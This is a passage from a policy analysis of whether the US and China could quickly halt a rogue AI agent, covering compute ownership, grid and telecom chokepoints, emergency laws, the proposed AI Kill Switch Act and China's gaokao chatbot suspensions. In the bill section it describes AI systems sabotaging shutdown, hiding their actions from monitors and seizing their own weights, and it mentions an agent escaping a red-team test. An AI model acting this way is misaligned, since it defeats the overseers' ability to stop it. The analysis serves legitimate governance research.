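These numbers could easily be wrong by half. The carriers probably run some of the 94 sites, which would shorten the list. The capacity figures mix calculations at different levels of precision and include planned expansions, which would make the local sites look more important than they are.

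Idle sites matter even more, because if 80% of the local capacity were switched off, the eight large organisations would hold about 84% of what remained running. Tom's Hardware reports that some operators shut down whole facilities to avoid paying for electricity and maintenance. But unused servers that are still running would still have to be halted, since a rogue agent could move onto them. The government may also hand failing centres to more capable operators, as industry insiders expect, which would leave fewer organisations to call.

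A halt to the most capable Chinese models may have to reach only a few organisations. Omdia analyst Guang Yang thinks private hyperscalers dominate Chinese AI, which implies that a handful of companies run most of the systems that matter. If so, a national count that included local data centers would overstate the problem, at least until an AI agent started using those centers.

Officials tracing machines through chip makers' delivery records would need records from only a few companies. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms have made AI chips equivalent to about 904,000 Nvidia H100s. Huawei made about 700,000 of these, and Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head together made 90%. Smuggled Nvidia chips would have no such records.

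### Power suppliers and network carriers

State Grid, China Southern Power Grid and Inner Mongolia Power supply electricity to nearly all of mainland China. Strider and SCSP found AI data centers in every provincial-level region except Tibet. If the other 30 mainland regions had equal amounts of compute, State Grid would cover 24 of them, or 80%, and adding China Southern would bring the total to 97%. But compute is unevenly distributed, and the national computing hubs in Guangdong, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia lie partly or wholly outside State Grid's territory. Halting 80% of compute might therefore require two companies, and halting 90% might require all three. Each company would still have to pass the order down to the local staff who operate the switches.

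The number of American utilities a halt would have to reach depends on how many sites share one. A rough estimate assumes that the 15.6 million H100e of the identified American owners sit in clusters as large as xAI's two data centers around Memphis, and that each cluster has its own utility. Fifteen utilities would then supply half the compute, 23 would supply 80%, and 26 would supply 90%. Most sites are smaller, which would raise these numbers, but many share a supplier, as in northern Virginia, which would lower them. Some of the compute is abroad. The estimate is still good enough to show that a halt through the power supply would involve dozens of American companies, compared with two or three Chinese ones.

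If every large data center in China buys lines from all three state-owned carriers, isolating any share of the country's compute from the network would require reaching all three.

In the United States, the number of organisations a halt would have to reach depends on whether Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which run their own backbones, agree to disconnect their data centers. Two of them could isolate half of the identified compute this way, and all four could isolate 82%. Isolating 90% would take eight organisations, the four companies plus AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and Zayo, if the remaining owners bought their connections from those carriers. If one of the four companies refused, outsiders would have to close its links with hundreds of other networks.

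| Organisations to reach | 50% of compute | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owners, United States | 2–3 | 4–7 | 5 to more than 23 |
| Chip owners, China | up to 8 | 19–63 | 41–83 |
| Power suppliers, United States | about 15 | about 23 | about 26 |
| Power suppliers, China | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 |
| Network operators, United States | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Network carriers, China | 3 | 3 | 3 |

American officials could therefore reach most of their country's compute through a few chip owners, while Chinese officials could reach nearly all of theirs through a few grid companies or telecom carriers.

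### The chance that every organisation complies

Suppose that a halt needs n organisations to act and that each complies within the hour with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that all of them comply is q to the power n. If q is 0.95, this is about 0.77 for the five American hyperscalers and 0.12 for the 41 Chinese owners in the more favourable tally.

For a 90% chance that all fifty organisations comply, each would need a probability of compliance, q, of about 0.998. That would be hard for a local data center with one technician on the night shift to achieve. Google presumably has engineers on duty at all hours, so using the same q for both overstates the small operator's reliability.

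The 0.95 is only an illustration, and the organisations probably wouldn't act independently, because the same problem could keep many of them from complying at once. Every company's lawyers might doubt that the order was lawful, or the agent might have broken into the system that carries the orders. Organisations also copy each other. If Microsoft's engineers heard that Google had already shut down its affected servers, they would probably hesitate less.

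Such links can have a large effect. If each of ten organisations complies with probability 0.95, but their failures may be linked in any way, the probability that all ten comply can be anywhere from 0.50, if no two ever fail together, to 0.95, if they all fail on the same occasions. For fifty organisations the range is 0 to 0.95, so the formula alone predicts little.

State ownership could help China most when a halt has to reach many organisations. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Beijing issues a clear order in time, and that each of fifty organisations then has a 99% chance of complying. The chance that all fifty comply is 54%, compared with 8% for fifty organisations that act independently and each have a 95% chance of halting. But if officials in Beijing hesitated, perhaps nobody would act. American companies could each decide for themselves, so one company's delay need not hold up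 the others.

### Where the system runs

A halt often doesn't need every organisation to comply. If fifty organisations each held 2% of the compute and each complied independently with probability 0.95, on average 95% of it would stop, and the chance of stopping less than 80% would be tiny. If two organisations each held half, the average would also be 95%, but there would be nearly a 10% chance that at least half the compute kept running. Concentration makes both a complete halt and a very bad failure more likely. If Google alone failed to act, a quarter of the world's recorded AI compute would keep running.

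Whether a partial halt is enough depends on where the dangerous system runs. A large training run needs thousands of chips working together, usually on one campus, so shutting down that campus would stop the run even if the rest of the country's compute kept operating. If an agent had not spread beyond one rented rack, only the cloud provider would need to act.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers of compute in 2026, so those three companies and OpenAI itself could stop most of what OpenAI runs. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading American developers together probably used less than half. An order to those developers alone would probably leave most of the world's AI compute running.

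If a halt missed the last few percent of compute, an agent that copies itself would still have a great deal to run on. Five percent of the identified American owners' compute is about 780,000 H100e, more than xAI owned at the end of 2025.

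## What each government may legally order

In an emergency, the Chinese government may legally close premises, cut communications and control electricity, although no national law applies these powers to AI by name. The US government has no general power to stop a data center. Congress has given it several narrower powers for wars, foreign threats and electricity shortages, each of which would cover only some AI emergencies. A bill before Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the federal government order an AI company to shut down a model, but was still in committee in late November 2026.

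| Country | Instrument | Binding? | Could it stop a domestic AI cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025) | Yes | Yes, by cutting network lines or by orders to the operator |
| China | Emergency Response Law (revised 2024) | Yes | Probably, including by cutting power |
| China | Incident-reporting measures (2025) | Yes | No |
| China | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Yes | No, but regulators can suspend a public AI service |
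| China | National Emergency Response Plan (2025) | On officials | No |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework (2025) | No | No |
| US | Communications Act, section 706 | Yes | Only its network lines, in war or under threat of war |
| US | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Yes | Only if the threat and some of the property are foreign |
| US | Export controls | Yes | No, only foreign access to it |
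| US | Defense Production Act | Yes | Doubtful, though it could redirect the compute |
| US | Federal Power Act | Yes | Only in a grid emergency |
| US | Texas Senate Bill 6 | Yes, in Texas | Large new sites, when electricity is short |
| US | AI Kill Switch Act | No, a bill | Would reach companies that run the largest models |

### Chinese laws that could stop a data center

Article 60 of China's Cybersecurity Law permits "temporary measures such as restrictions on network communications" in specified regions, in the translation by Georgetown's CSET. The measures must be necessary for national security and public order, or to deal with a major sudden incident, and the State Council, China's cabinet, must decide on or approve them. Older commentary on Chinese network shutdowns cites this power under its former number, Article 58. The legislature amended the law in October 2025, with effect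 from January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*.

If the rogue agent were in Alibaba's data centers at Zhangbei, officials with the State Council's approval could have the carriers cut the county's connections. Article 60 covers regions, so it fits a county better than a single customer. It mentions communications but not chips or electricity, though the words "such as" leave room for other measures.

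Article 57 would probably be more useful against a single agent. When a cybersecurity incident occurs, officials must require network operators to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" to keep the harm from growing. Network operators include anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over one, so the term covers Alibaba's cloud business as well as the carriers. Officials could therefore order Alibaba to suspend the agent's account without the State Council's approval. An agent that broke into other companies' systems would clearly cause such an incident, but a model that ignored instructions inside its own developer's laboratory might not. In that case officials could turn to the new Article 58, which lets provincial or higher departments summon the head of a company whose network poses "relatively significant security risks". The company must then fix the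 problem as they require.

The fines are small for a large company. The maximum for neglecting security duties is 10 million yuan (about 1.4 million dollars), which applies when the neglect causes critical infrastructure to lose its main functions. Regulators can also suspend a business or revoke its licence for some violations, such as serving customers without checking their identity. These penalties come after the event and would do little to speed up a halt.

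The *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)*, from the National People's Congress, grants the broadest powers. It has been in force since November 2024 and covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and "social security incidents" (threats to public order such as riots or terrorist attacks). After a disaster, accident or epidemic, the responsible government may close premises, restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that could worsen the harm. In a social security incident, it may control the supply of electricity, gas and water to a specific area. Of the laws in the table, this one comes closest to letting officials cut a data center's power because of what is happening inside it.

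China's Emergency Response Law has no category for AI, so officials would first have to classify the incident. This would be easy if an agent had disrupted hospitals or payments, because under the Cybersecurity Law, cyber incidents that cause sudden emergencies or industrial accidents are already handled under the Emergency Response Law. An agent that had only copied itself to new servers would be harder to classify, but the Emergency Response Law also covers events that have not yet caused serious harm but could.

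The revision made it easier to issue orders. An order from an emergency command body now has the same force as one from the government that set it up, and that government bears the legal responsibility, according to Huanqiu's *11月起,这些新规将影响你我生活!* (2024). Beijing could therefore create a headquarters for an AI emergency whose orders would bind companies without new legislation. The revision also increased penalties for authorities that respond poorly and tightened surveillance of media coverage of emergencies, according to Reuters' *China tightens disaster laws, enhances information control* (2024). The penalties might make officials act sooner, or wait for a superior to share the blame. Tighter control of the news would make it harder for Washington to learn from the Chinese press whether a halt had happened.

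China also sets short deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents. Under measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, that took effect in November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure must report a serious incident within one hour, and other network operators within four. Officials who receive a report of a major incident must pass it to the national level within an hour, or within half an hour if it involves critical infrastructure. The measures do not specify who then decides on a halt, but they could allow national officials to learn of a problem on the day it begins.

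### Chinese plans and guidelines on AI

The Chinese documents that discuss AI emergencies in most detail have little or no legal force. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Chinese universities, explains what each one does. The National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security as an area that needs "mass monitoring and prevention", which is about detecting problems early. The plan directs officials through the government hierarchy but gives them no new power over companies.

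The AI Safety Governance Framework is non-binding guidance from a national standards committee and China's computer emergency response team. Its September 2025 update added "prevent loss of control" as a governance principle. That month the standards committee also issued non-binding emergency guidelines for generative AI services. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. A company that followed them would notice an incident sooner and have a plan ready, but officials could not punish a company simply for ignoring them.

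Under China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, providers whose models could influence public opinion must register them and pass a security assessment before release. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, regulators can order it to suspend the service. But the measures apply to services for the public and exempt models that a company only develops or uses internally, so they would not cover an agent that escaped from a laboratory before release. Officials would have to use the Cybersecurity Law or the Emergency Response Law instead.

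Zhang and colleagues think these rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, with catastrophe a secondary concern. They want regulators to require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to safety measures for each level of danger. Even then, the rules would govern what developers do before an emergency without specifying who may order a halt during one.

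### American powers over networks, foreign property and exports

Congress has passed no law on stopping AI systems, as the law professor Oren Perez points out in *The Law of Stop*. Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026 recognises the risks of AI agents but does not specify who may order a halt, and it expressly avoids creating a licensing requirement for new models. A president facing a rogue AI agent would have to rely on older laws.

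Section 706 of the Communications Act is the law most often called an internet kill switch. It lets the president act on radio in a war or "a state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency". To act on wires, which include the fiber that connects data centers, the president must proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States". He may then close any facility for wire communication, or put it under government control and compensate the owners. Congress added the power over wires in 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor.

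An AI agent that escaped from an American company would not easily count as a threat of war. If a foreign government were using the agent in an attack, the president could probably close the lines to a data center. To close the data center itself, the government would have to argue that its chips are part of a communications facility, and no court has settled whether they are.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers threats with a source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". After declaring an emergency, the president can block transactions and property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. If a foreign customer had rented the servers, the government could block the account, perhaps within hours. In January 2021, President Trump told the Commerce Department to write rules for restricting foreign customers' accounts at American cloud companies,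 and the department proposed such rules in 2024. If the agent had started on an American company's machines and stayed there, the threat would have no foreign source, even if the company had foreign shareholders.

Export controls regulate what leaves the country and what foreign nationals inside it may receive. They do not cover an American using an American cluster. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive on two Anthropic models barred only foreign nationals. The models went offline for everybody because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company that could check could have kept serving Americans and running the models on its own servers.

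### American powers over production and electricity

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of others when this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The government might use these powers to take over part of a cloud company's capacity, for example to trace the agent or run defensive software. This work would displace other customers, perhaps including the agent. But the Act is meant to get things produced, so a company could object that it doesn't cover an order simply to stop work. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them.

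One provision of the Act would still help in a halt because it protects companies from damages for acts that result from complying with an order under the Act. An American cloud company that shut down a hundred customers could be sued by all of them, and its lawyers might care more about this protection than about the threat of a fine.

Federal emergency orders on electricity mostly serve to keep power flowing. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Department can order "temporary connections of facilities" and the generation or delivery of electricity in a shortage or other emergency. During a winter storm in January 2026, it authorised the Texas grid operator to call on backup generators at data centers, which relieved the grid without stopping the computers. Another part of the Act, added by Congress in 2015, covers cyberattacks on the grid. Once the president has declared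 a grid security emergency, the Energy Secretary can issue emergency orders without a hearing, for up to 15 days at a time. The Secretary could plausibly order utilities to disconnect the data center running the rogue agent if the agent were attacking the grid, but probably not if it were stealing money from banks.

Texas has come closest to requiring a physical off switch for AI data centers. Senate Bill 6, which the state passed in 2025, applies to electricity users of 75 megawatts or more, including the largest AI sites. Those that connect to the grid after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their load when the grid operator orders emergency power cuts. Sites with enough backup generation may have to switch to it before the cuts begin, in which case the chips would keep running. The law authorizes these cuts only during an electricity shortage, so in an AI emergency a utility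 could disconnect a new cluster but would need legal authority from another source.

Ordinary criminal law may be a faster way than any of these to stop an agent running on a few servers. A federal judge can issue a warrant over the telephone to search or seize computers that contain evidence of a crime. Since 2016, one judge has been able to authorise remote access to hijacked computers across the country. In January 2024, the Justice Department announced that it had used such warrants to remove malware linked to Chinese state hackers from hundreds of American routers. Lawyers could dispute who committed the crime when an uncontrolled agent breaks into a bank, but a warrant requires only probable cause. A warrant would be of little use if officials did not know which machines to list, or wanted to stop all of a company's AI compute as a precaution.

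### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. It would cover a company that offers an AI system to others if the computing power used to develop the system costs more than $100 million at American cloud prices and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test would exclude new models, since they earned nothing the year before. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update the definitions every year and could close this gap.

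A covered company would have to keep the ability to stop its model running, end users' access, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the model down completely. It would have to report a covered incident to DHS within 15 days of learning of it. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- the AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the AI hides its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or shutdown systems;
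- the AI does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting hold of its own weights without authorisation.

If DHS determined that such an incident had occurred, it could order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records and tell users about the order where possible. DHS would check compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. Fines would be up to $2 million a day for violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in revenue from the system would lose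 all of it in 25 days. But DHS could impose a fine only after notice and a hearing, so it could not fine the company in the first hours of an emergency.

Fifteen days is long compared with the hours that Chinese operators have to report. California requires large AI developers to report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit, according to Zhang and colleagues. DHS can issue an order only once it knows about an incident, so if the company used its full 15 days, the department would have to learn of the danger from a victim or a journalist.

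Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), described a power to slow or shut down an AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower because it requires an incident, not just a dangerous ability. DHS would not have to wait for deaths, since an AI system resisting shutdown or pursuing an unintended goal counts as a covered incident.

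The exclusion of testing is a larger problem. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The Hugging Face breach began in such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore raises the question of whether the bill would have covered the breach. DHS could argue that a test no longer counts as one when the agent reaches somebody else's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment". OpenAI could reply that the bill did not cover the unreleased model, which was not on sale. A court might have to settle the dispute during an emergency.

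The bill would also give DHS power over the company that offers the AI, but not over everyone who could stop it. If the agent stole its model's weights and ran them on a small cloud company's servers, only that company could stop the copy, but the bill would not cover a firm with less than $500 million in revenue from the system. DHS could ask the cloud company for help, or the Justice Department could seek a warrant.

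In late November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, it lapses and he would have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may be better in the new Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat. But President Trump has threatened to veto Democratic bills, as Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan interest but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. On 4 December, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that there was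 no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation.

In September, one senator's objection, rather than a vote, blocked a similar bill in the Senate. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, and Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection is enough to defeat such a request. Kennedy's bill would have required a kill switch in advanced models but let the companies decide whether to use it, so the government would not have gained any power to order a halt.

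Paul worried that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into their tools for analysing prescriptions. The House bill partly addresses this concern, because its thresholds exclude most software and it would have DHS consider backup systems for operations that depend on a model. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates raised a different objection, telling NBC that AI systems do not yet seize computers on their own and become impossible to switch off. He would rather require monitoring. Monitoring would address the 15-day gap better than the bill does, but someone would still need the right to act on the findings.

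### Courts, property and approval chains

American companies can challenge an emergency order in court, and a president who acts without a statute often loses. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. A federal judge ruled against him three weeks later, and the Supreme Court did the same within two months of the seizure. A court today could issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two, but a six-hour halt would probably be over by then. Courts are more likely to matter in a halt that lasts for weeks. They also matter at the start, because a company's lawyers may advise it to refuse an order they expect a judge to overturn.

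A free-speech claim has already blocked an emergency order against software. In September 2020 a federal judge in California stopped an order against the messaging app WeChat, issued under the government's emergency economic powers, because the app's users had raised serious questions under the First Amendment. A judge in Washington, D.C., stopped part of a similar order against TikTok because Congress had excluded "informational materials" from those powers. In January 2025, however, the Supreme Court upheld an act of Congress, rather than an emergency order, that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. An order to stop an AI agent because it was breaking into banks would also be easier to defend in court than one aimed at what a model writes.

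Property claims would be less of an obstacle to an immediate halt. The Fifth Amendment may entitle an owner to compensation, but it does not usually prevent the government from acting first. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut down surface mines without a prior hearing when they posed an imminent danger to the public. Similarly, under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied, but the company could still go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

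In China, a company can sue a government agency, but a lawsuit does not normally suspend the agency's order, and courts cannot hear challenges to acts of state in defense or foreign affairs. Judges also work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Alibaba would therefore have little chance of blocking a halt order in court. This makes orders easier to enforce but mistaken ones harder to reverse, because the company would have to persuade the officials who gave the order, or their superiors.

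Delay in China is more likely to come from the approval chain. Restrictions on a region's communications need the State Council's approval. Under the Emergency Response Law, a local government normally leads the response to an emergency in its own area, but an emergency that crosses boundaries goes to the government above the areas involved. The central government would therefore handle an agent running in both Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. Officials would also have to agree on whether it was a cyber incident, an accident or a threat to public order, because that would affect which department took charge and whether that department could cut the electricity. If they disagreed, no judge would settle the matter, and they would have to wait for a sufficiently senior official to decide.

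### What the texts leave open

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully settled how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, or when the system could restart. Perez also studied AI incidents in which a stop was possible but absent. The missing element was mostly legal or institutional when the harm was informational, economic or societal, and mostly technical when the harm was physical or the system was an AI agent. Two language models classified the incidents, so the proportions are rough, but the difference suggests better laws would help least with the systems most likely to need an emergency halt.

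Published laws also understate what Beijing can get done, and perhaps what Washington can. Chinese officials can send a company an unpublished instruction, and the company may obey without asking for its legal basis. In the United States, the June 2026 directive to Anthropic remains unpublished, and its precise legal basis is still unstated, according to Perez.

The texts also set no fixed deadlines, so either could allow twenty minutes or two days. Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law sets no time limit for the State Council's decision, and the American bill would require a company to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had carried out an order.

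## How party and state direct private Chinese firms

Chinese officials can get competing AI companies to restrict their services during the same hours, apparently without publishing an order. The clearest case is the university entrance exam, when the leading chatbots stop answering photographed questions. But the companies had weeks to prepare and lost little by complying. Officials have also steered private firms away from Nvidia chips, a change that hurt the firms more and met more resistance. Neither case involved stopping a training run or a whole data center without warning.

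Alibaba is a private company, so officials would depend on their influence over its managers to suspend a rogue agent's account there. They exercise that influence in several ways.

### Party committees and golden shares

China's Company Law requires companies to let the Communist Party set up organisations inside them, and the party's constitution calls for one wherever at least three members work. *Techno-Federalism*, Wu's 2025 article on AI regulation in China and the United States, reports that more than 48% of registered companies had a party cell by 2018, and more than 92% of large companies had one by 2023. These figures are weak evidence of the dramatic rise Wu describes, because the second covers only large companies, which are more likely to employ three party members.

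The cells supervise the board and keep the company's activities in line with party principles, according to Wu. Their effect on particular decisions is harder to establish because companies rarely publish what their party committees discuss. ByteDance's committee did not keep the company out of trouble in April 2018, when the broadcasting regulator directly ordered it to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for sharing jokes. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised the next day and promised to strengthen party work in the company and raise the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. In an emergency halt, a party secretary might help most by confirming to doubtful managers that an order was genuine and urgent.

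A golden share is a small state shareholding, often 1%, that carries special rights such as a board seat. In April 2021 a company backed by a fund linked to the internet regulator bought 1% of one of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiaries and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. In January 2023 a similar investor took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou.

Both stakes are in subsidiaries that handle media and content, which the regulator mainly wanted to influence. A director there has no formal say over Alibaba's separate cloud business. Even a director on the cloud business's board could not personally shut down its servers. The stakes probably matter more as a reminder that the state is watching and as a source of information about the company.

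### Registration, summonses and app stores

Registration gives regulators the most leverage before a product is released. Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after regulators had approved it. A company that will soon need approval for its next model has a reason to cooperate on the current one. That incentive could help officials in an emergency, although refusing to register a model does not stop a copy that is already running.

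Losing a registration may not stop the product. In December 2021 the education ministry suspended its review of homework apps for primary and middle schools and ordered those already on its filing platform to be taken down (TechNode, *Chinese regulators suspend homework answer search apps*, 2021). Zuoyebang, one of the companies affected, said that people could still use its app and download it from app stores while it reapplied. Zuoyebang and a competitor, Yuanfudao's Xiaoyuan Souti, had recently begun to describe their apps as tools for parents and teachers. Developers needed approval from local education authorities before the ministry would list them again.

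A summons can work much faster. On 2 November 2020 four financial regulators called in Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and two executives of its payments affiliate Ant Group. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. Officials can therefore reach the head of a private company quickly and stop a share sale of that size. However, the exchange carried out the decision and only had to withhold permission. Finding and stopping an agent on thousands of servers would require work from the company itself.

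Officials can also order app stores to remove a product. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021, although regulators had reportedly suggested that it wait. Within two days the internet regulator barred Didi from registering new users, and on 4 July it ordered the stores to remove the app. People who already had the app could still book rides. Didi regained permission to register new users only in January 2023, after paying a fine of about 8 billion yuan.

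Didi's experience makes it less likely that a large company would ignore a similar warning today. But it shows that a company may treat a suggestion as optional until a regulator makes it an order. Removing an app from a store also leaves the servers behind it running, so the removal would not affect an AI agent that did not need new users.

### The exam-period suspensions

The gaokao, China's university entrance exam, takes place over two to four days each June. About 13 million students take it, and their scores largely decide which university they can attend. Exam authorities ban phones from exam rooms and use signal jammers, but a student who smuggled in a device could photograph a question and have an AI model answer it within seconds.

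In June 2025 several competing companies restricted their chatbots during a high-stakes exam. Ding (2025), in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*, reported that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours. When asked why, the chatbots replied that "this function cannot be used during the test period" and cited the fairness of the exam. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still recognised photos but refused to answer questions about a photographed test paper. Qwen told users that the service was frozen during exam hours from 7 to 10 June, and Doubao told them that the picture did not comply with the rules.

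The restrictions varied by company. According to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026), Doubao would identify an ordinary landscape but reject an exam question, while Kimi rejected every image. Alibaba's Tongyi and Quark apps closed their question-answering services but continued to recognise other pictures.

The restrictions returned for the 2026 exam, which began on 7 June. At half past eight that morning, before the exam started, 伍 and 霍 (2026, *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑*) sent Doubao a screenshot of a mock exam paper from outside an exam site in Shenzhen. On an iPhone, Doubao replied that the feature was closed to keep the exam fair and would reopen after each session. On a Huawei phone, it said only that the content of the image was unacceptable and the upload had failed. After the exam began, the reporters sent the same screenshot to Yuanbao,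 Qwen and DeepSeek, which also refused to answer.

| App | Company | Exam hours in June 2025 | Shenzhen test, 7 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | Tencent | Suspended photo recognition | Refused the mock paper |
| Kimi | Moonshot | Refused every image | Not tested |
| Qwen / Tongyi | Alibaba | Refused test papers, recognised other images | Refused the mock paper |
| Quark | Alibaba | Closed question answering, recognised other images | Not tested |
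| Doubao | ByteDance | Refused test papers, recognised other images | Refused the mock paper, with different messages on two phones |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Had similar restrictions | Refused the mock paper |

Doubao's two messages may explain why accounts of 2025 differ. Ding quoted the curt one, while Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) reports that a student who uploaded an exam paper in 2025 saw a polite notice about fairness. Both accounts could be right if the app's response already depended on the phone or on how someone uploaded the picture.

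Some companies expected the 2026 restrictions before they received official instructions. On 21 April the education ministry held a video conference with other agencies on exam security. On 26 May journalists asked several AI companies about rumours of a ban. A customer service representative for Doubao said that photo-based problem solving would be suspended, although the official notice had not yet arrived. Tencent expected to repeat its policy from the year before. Baidu had received no directive, and an iFlytek representative had seen no concrete instructions but thought all large models would probably have some limits.

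Three days later the state broadcaster CCTV reported that the major platforms had all confirmed special controls on exam-related features. According to CCTV's report, as relayed in 聯合新聞網's *大陸高考6月7、8日舉行 多家AI平台涉及考試功能將「限時上鎖」* (2026), the limits would apply only during exam hours and would not affect everyday conversation. Some homework tools for schoolchildren would also be limited.

Whether anyone ordered the suspensions is unclear. None of the official texts on exam security that have come to light contains such an order:

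- In May 2025 the education ministry issued rules saying that students should not use AI-generated content as answers in homework and tests. That month it also joined the internet regulator and the police in urging platforms to remove fake exam content, according to China Daily's *China to crackdown on illegal, fake college entrance exam information* (2025).
- The ministry's January 2026 notice on university admissions is addressed to provincial authorities and universities. It calls for signal blocking, better security gates and action against cheating by phone, without mentioning chatbots.
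- The April 2026 conference called for the prevention of high-tech cheating, but the account by Zou (2026), in *Education ministry calls for safe, fair college entrance examination*, does not mention AI features.

Press accounts differ on who initiated the restrictions on AI during China's college entrance exam. The Shandong radio commentary *科技向善，高考期间AI被“上锁”* (张, 林 and 张, 2026) calls them an industry consensus. 세계일보's *中, 대입시험 기간 AI 문제풀이 기능도 통제* (2026) says that AI platforms restricted features in 2025 to meet regulators' demands, and that the controls were stricter in 2026. The Korean newspaper names no document, and the Taiwanese account of the same CCTV report mentions no such demand.

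A private instruction seems likely, since Doubao's customer service representative was expecting an official notice. But customer service staff may not know what regulators have told their managers, and the companies may have acted partly on their own. After 2025, each knew what its rivals would do and how a cheating scandal would look if its app were the only one still answering. Either explanation would be useful to Beijing, since it would mean that officials can direct rival companies privately or that the companies anticipate what officials want.

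The suspensions are good evidence that rivals comply together. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, three of the largest private owners of compute in China, took part in both years. An American company might worry about losing customers to competitors while its own service was down, but in these suspensions no company gained an advantage by staying open.

The evidence on speed is much weaker. Nobody has reported how long a company took to switch the features off after receiving an instruction. The ministry fixes the exam dates long in advance, and by 2026 the companies had already been through the process once. In a loss of control, officials would have no date to plan around, and they might have to explain an unfamiliar danger to the companies before asking them to do anything.

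The companies also restricted only what their apps would answer. Their models and chips kept running, so this was not a shutdown at any of the four chokepoints. The Shenzhen test used one picture on four apps on one morning, so it could not show whether the restriction also covered business customers who connect their own software to a model, or people running a downloadable model such as DeepSeek's on their own machines. Those routes would matter much more to an agent looking for compute than to a student with a hidden phone.

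The differences between the apps may matter in a halt, too. It seems the companies agreed on the result, or were told it, but each chose its own method. Kimi's refusal of all images was simpler and more certain to work, while Qwen and Doubao inconvenienced fewer people. If officials told four cloud companies to "contain" an agent, one might suspend a single account and another might shut a whole region. *豆包、騰訊元寶…中國高考期間 多家AI平台證實禁識圖答題* (世界新聞網, 2026) reports that even the modest exam restrictions drew complaints from parents, students and office workers who rely on the features.

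### Guidance on foreign chips

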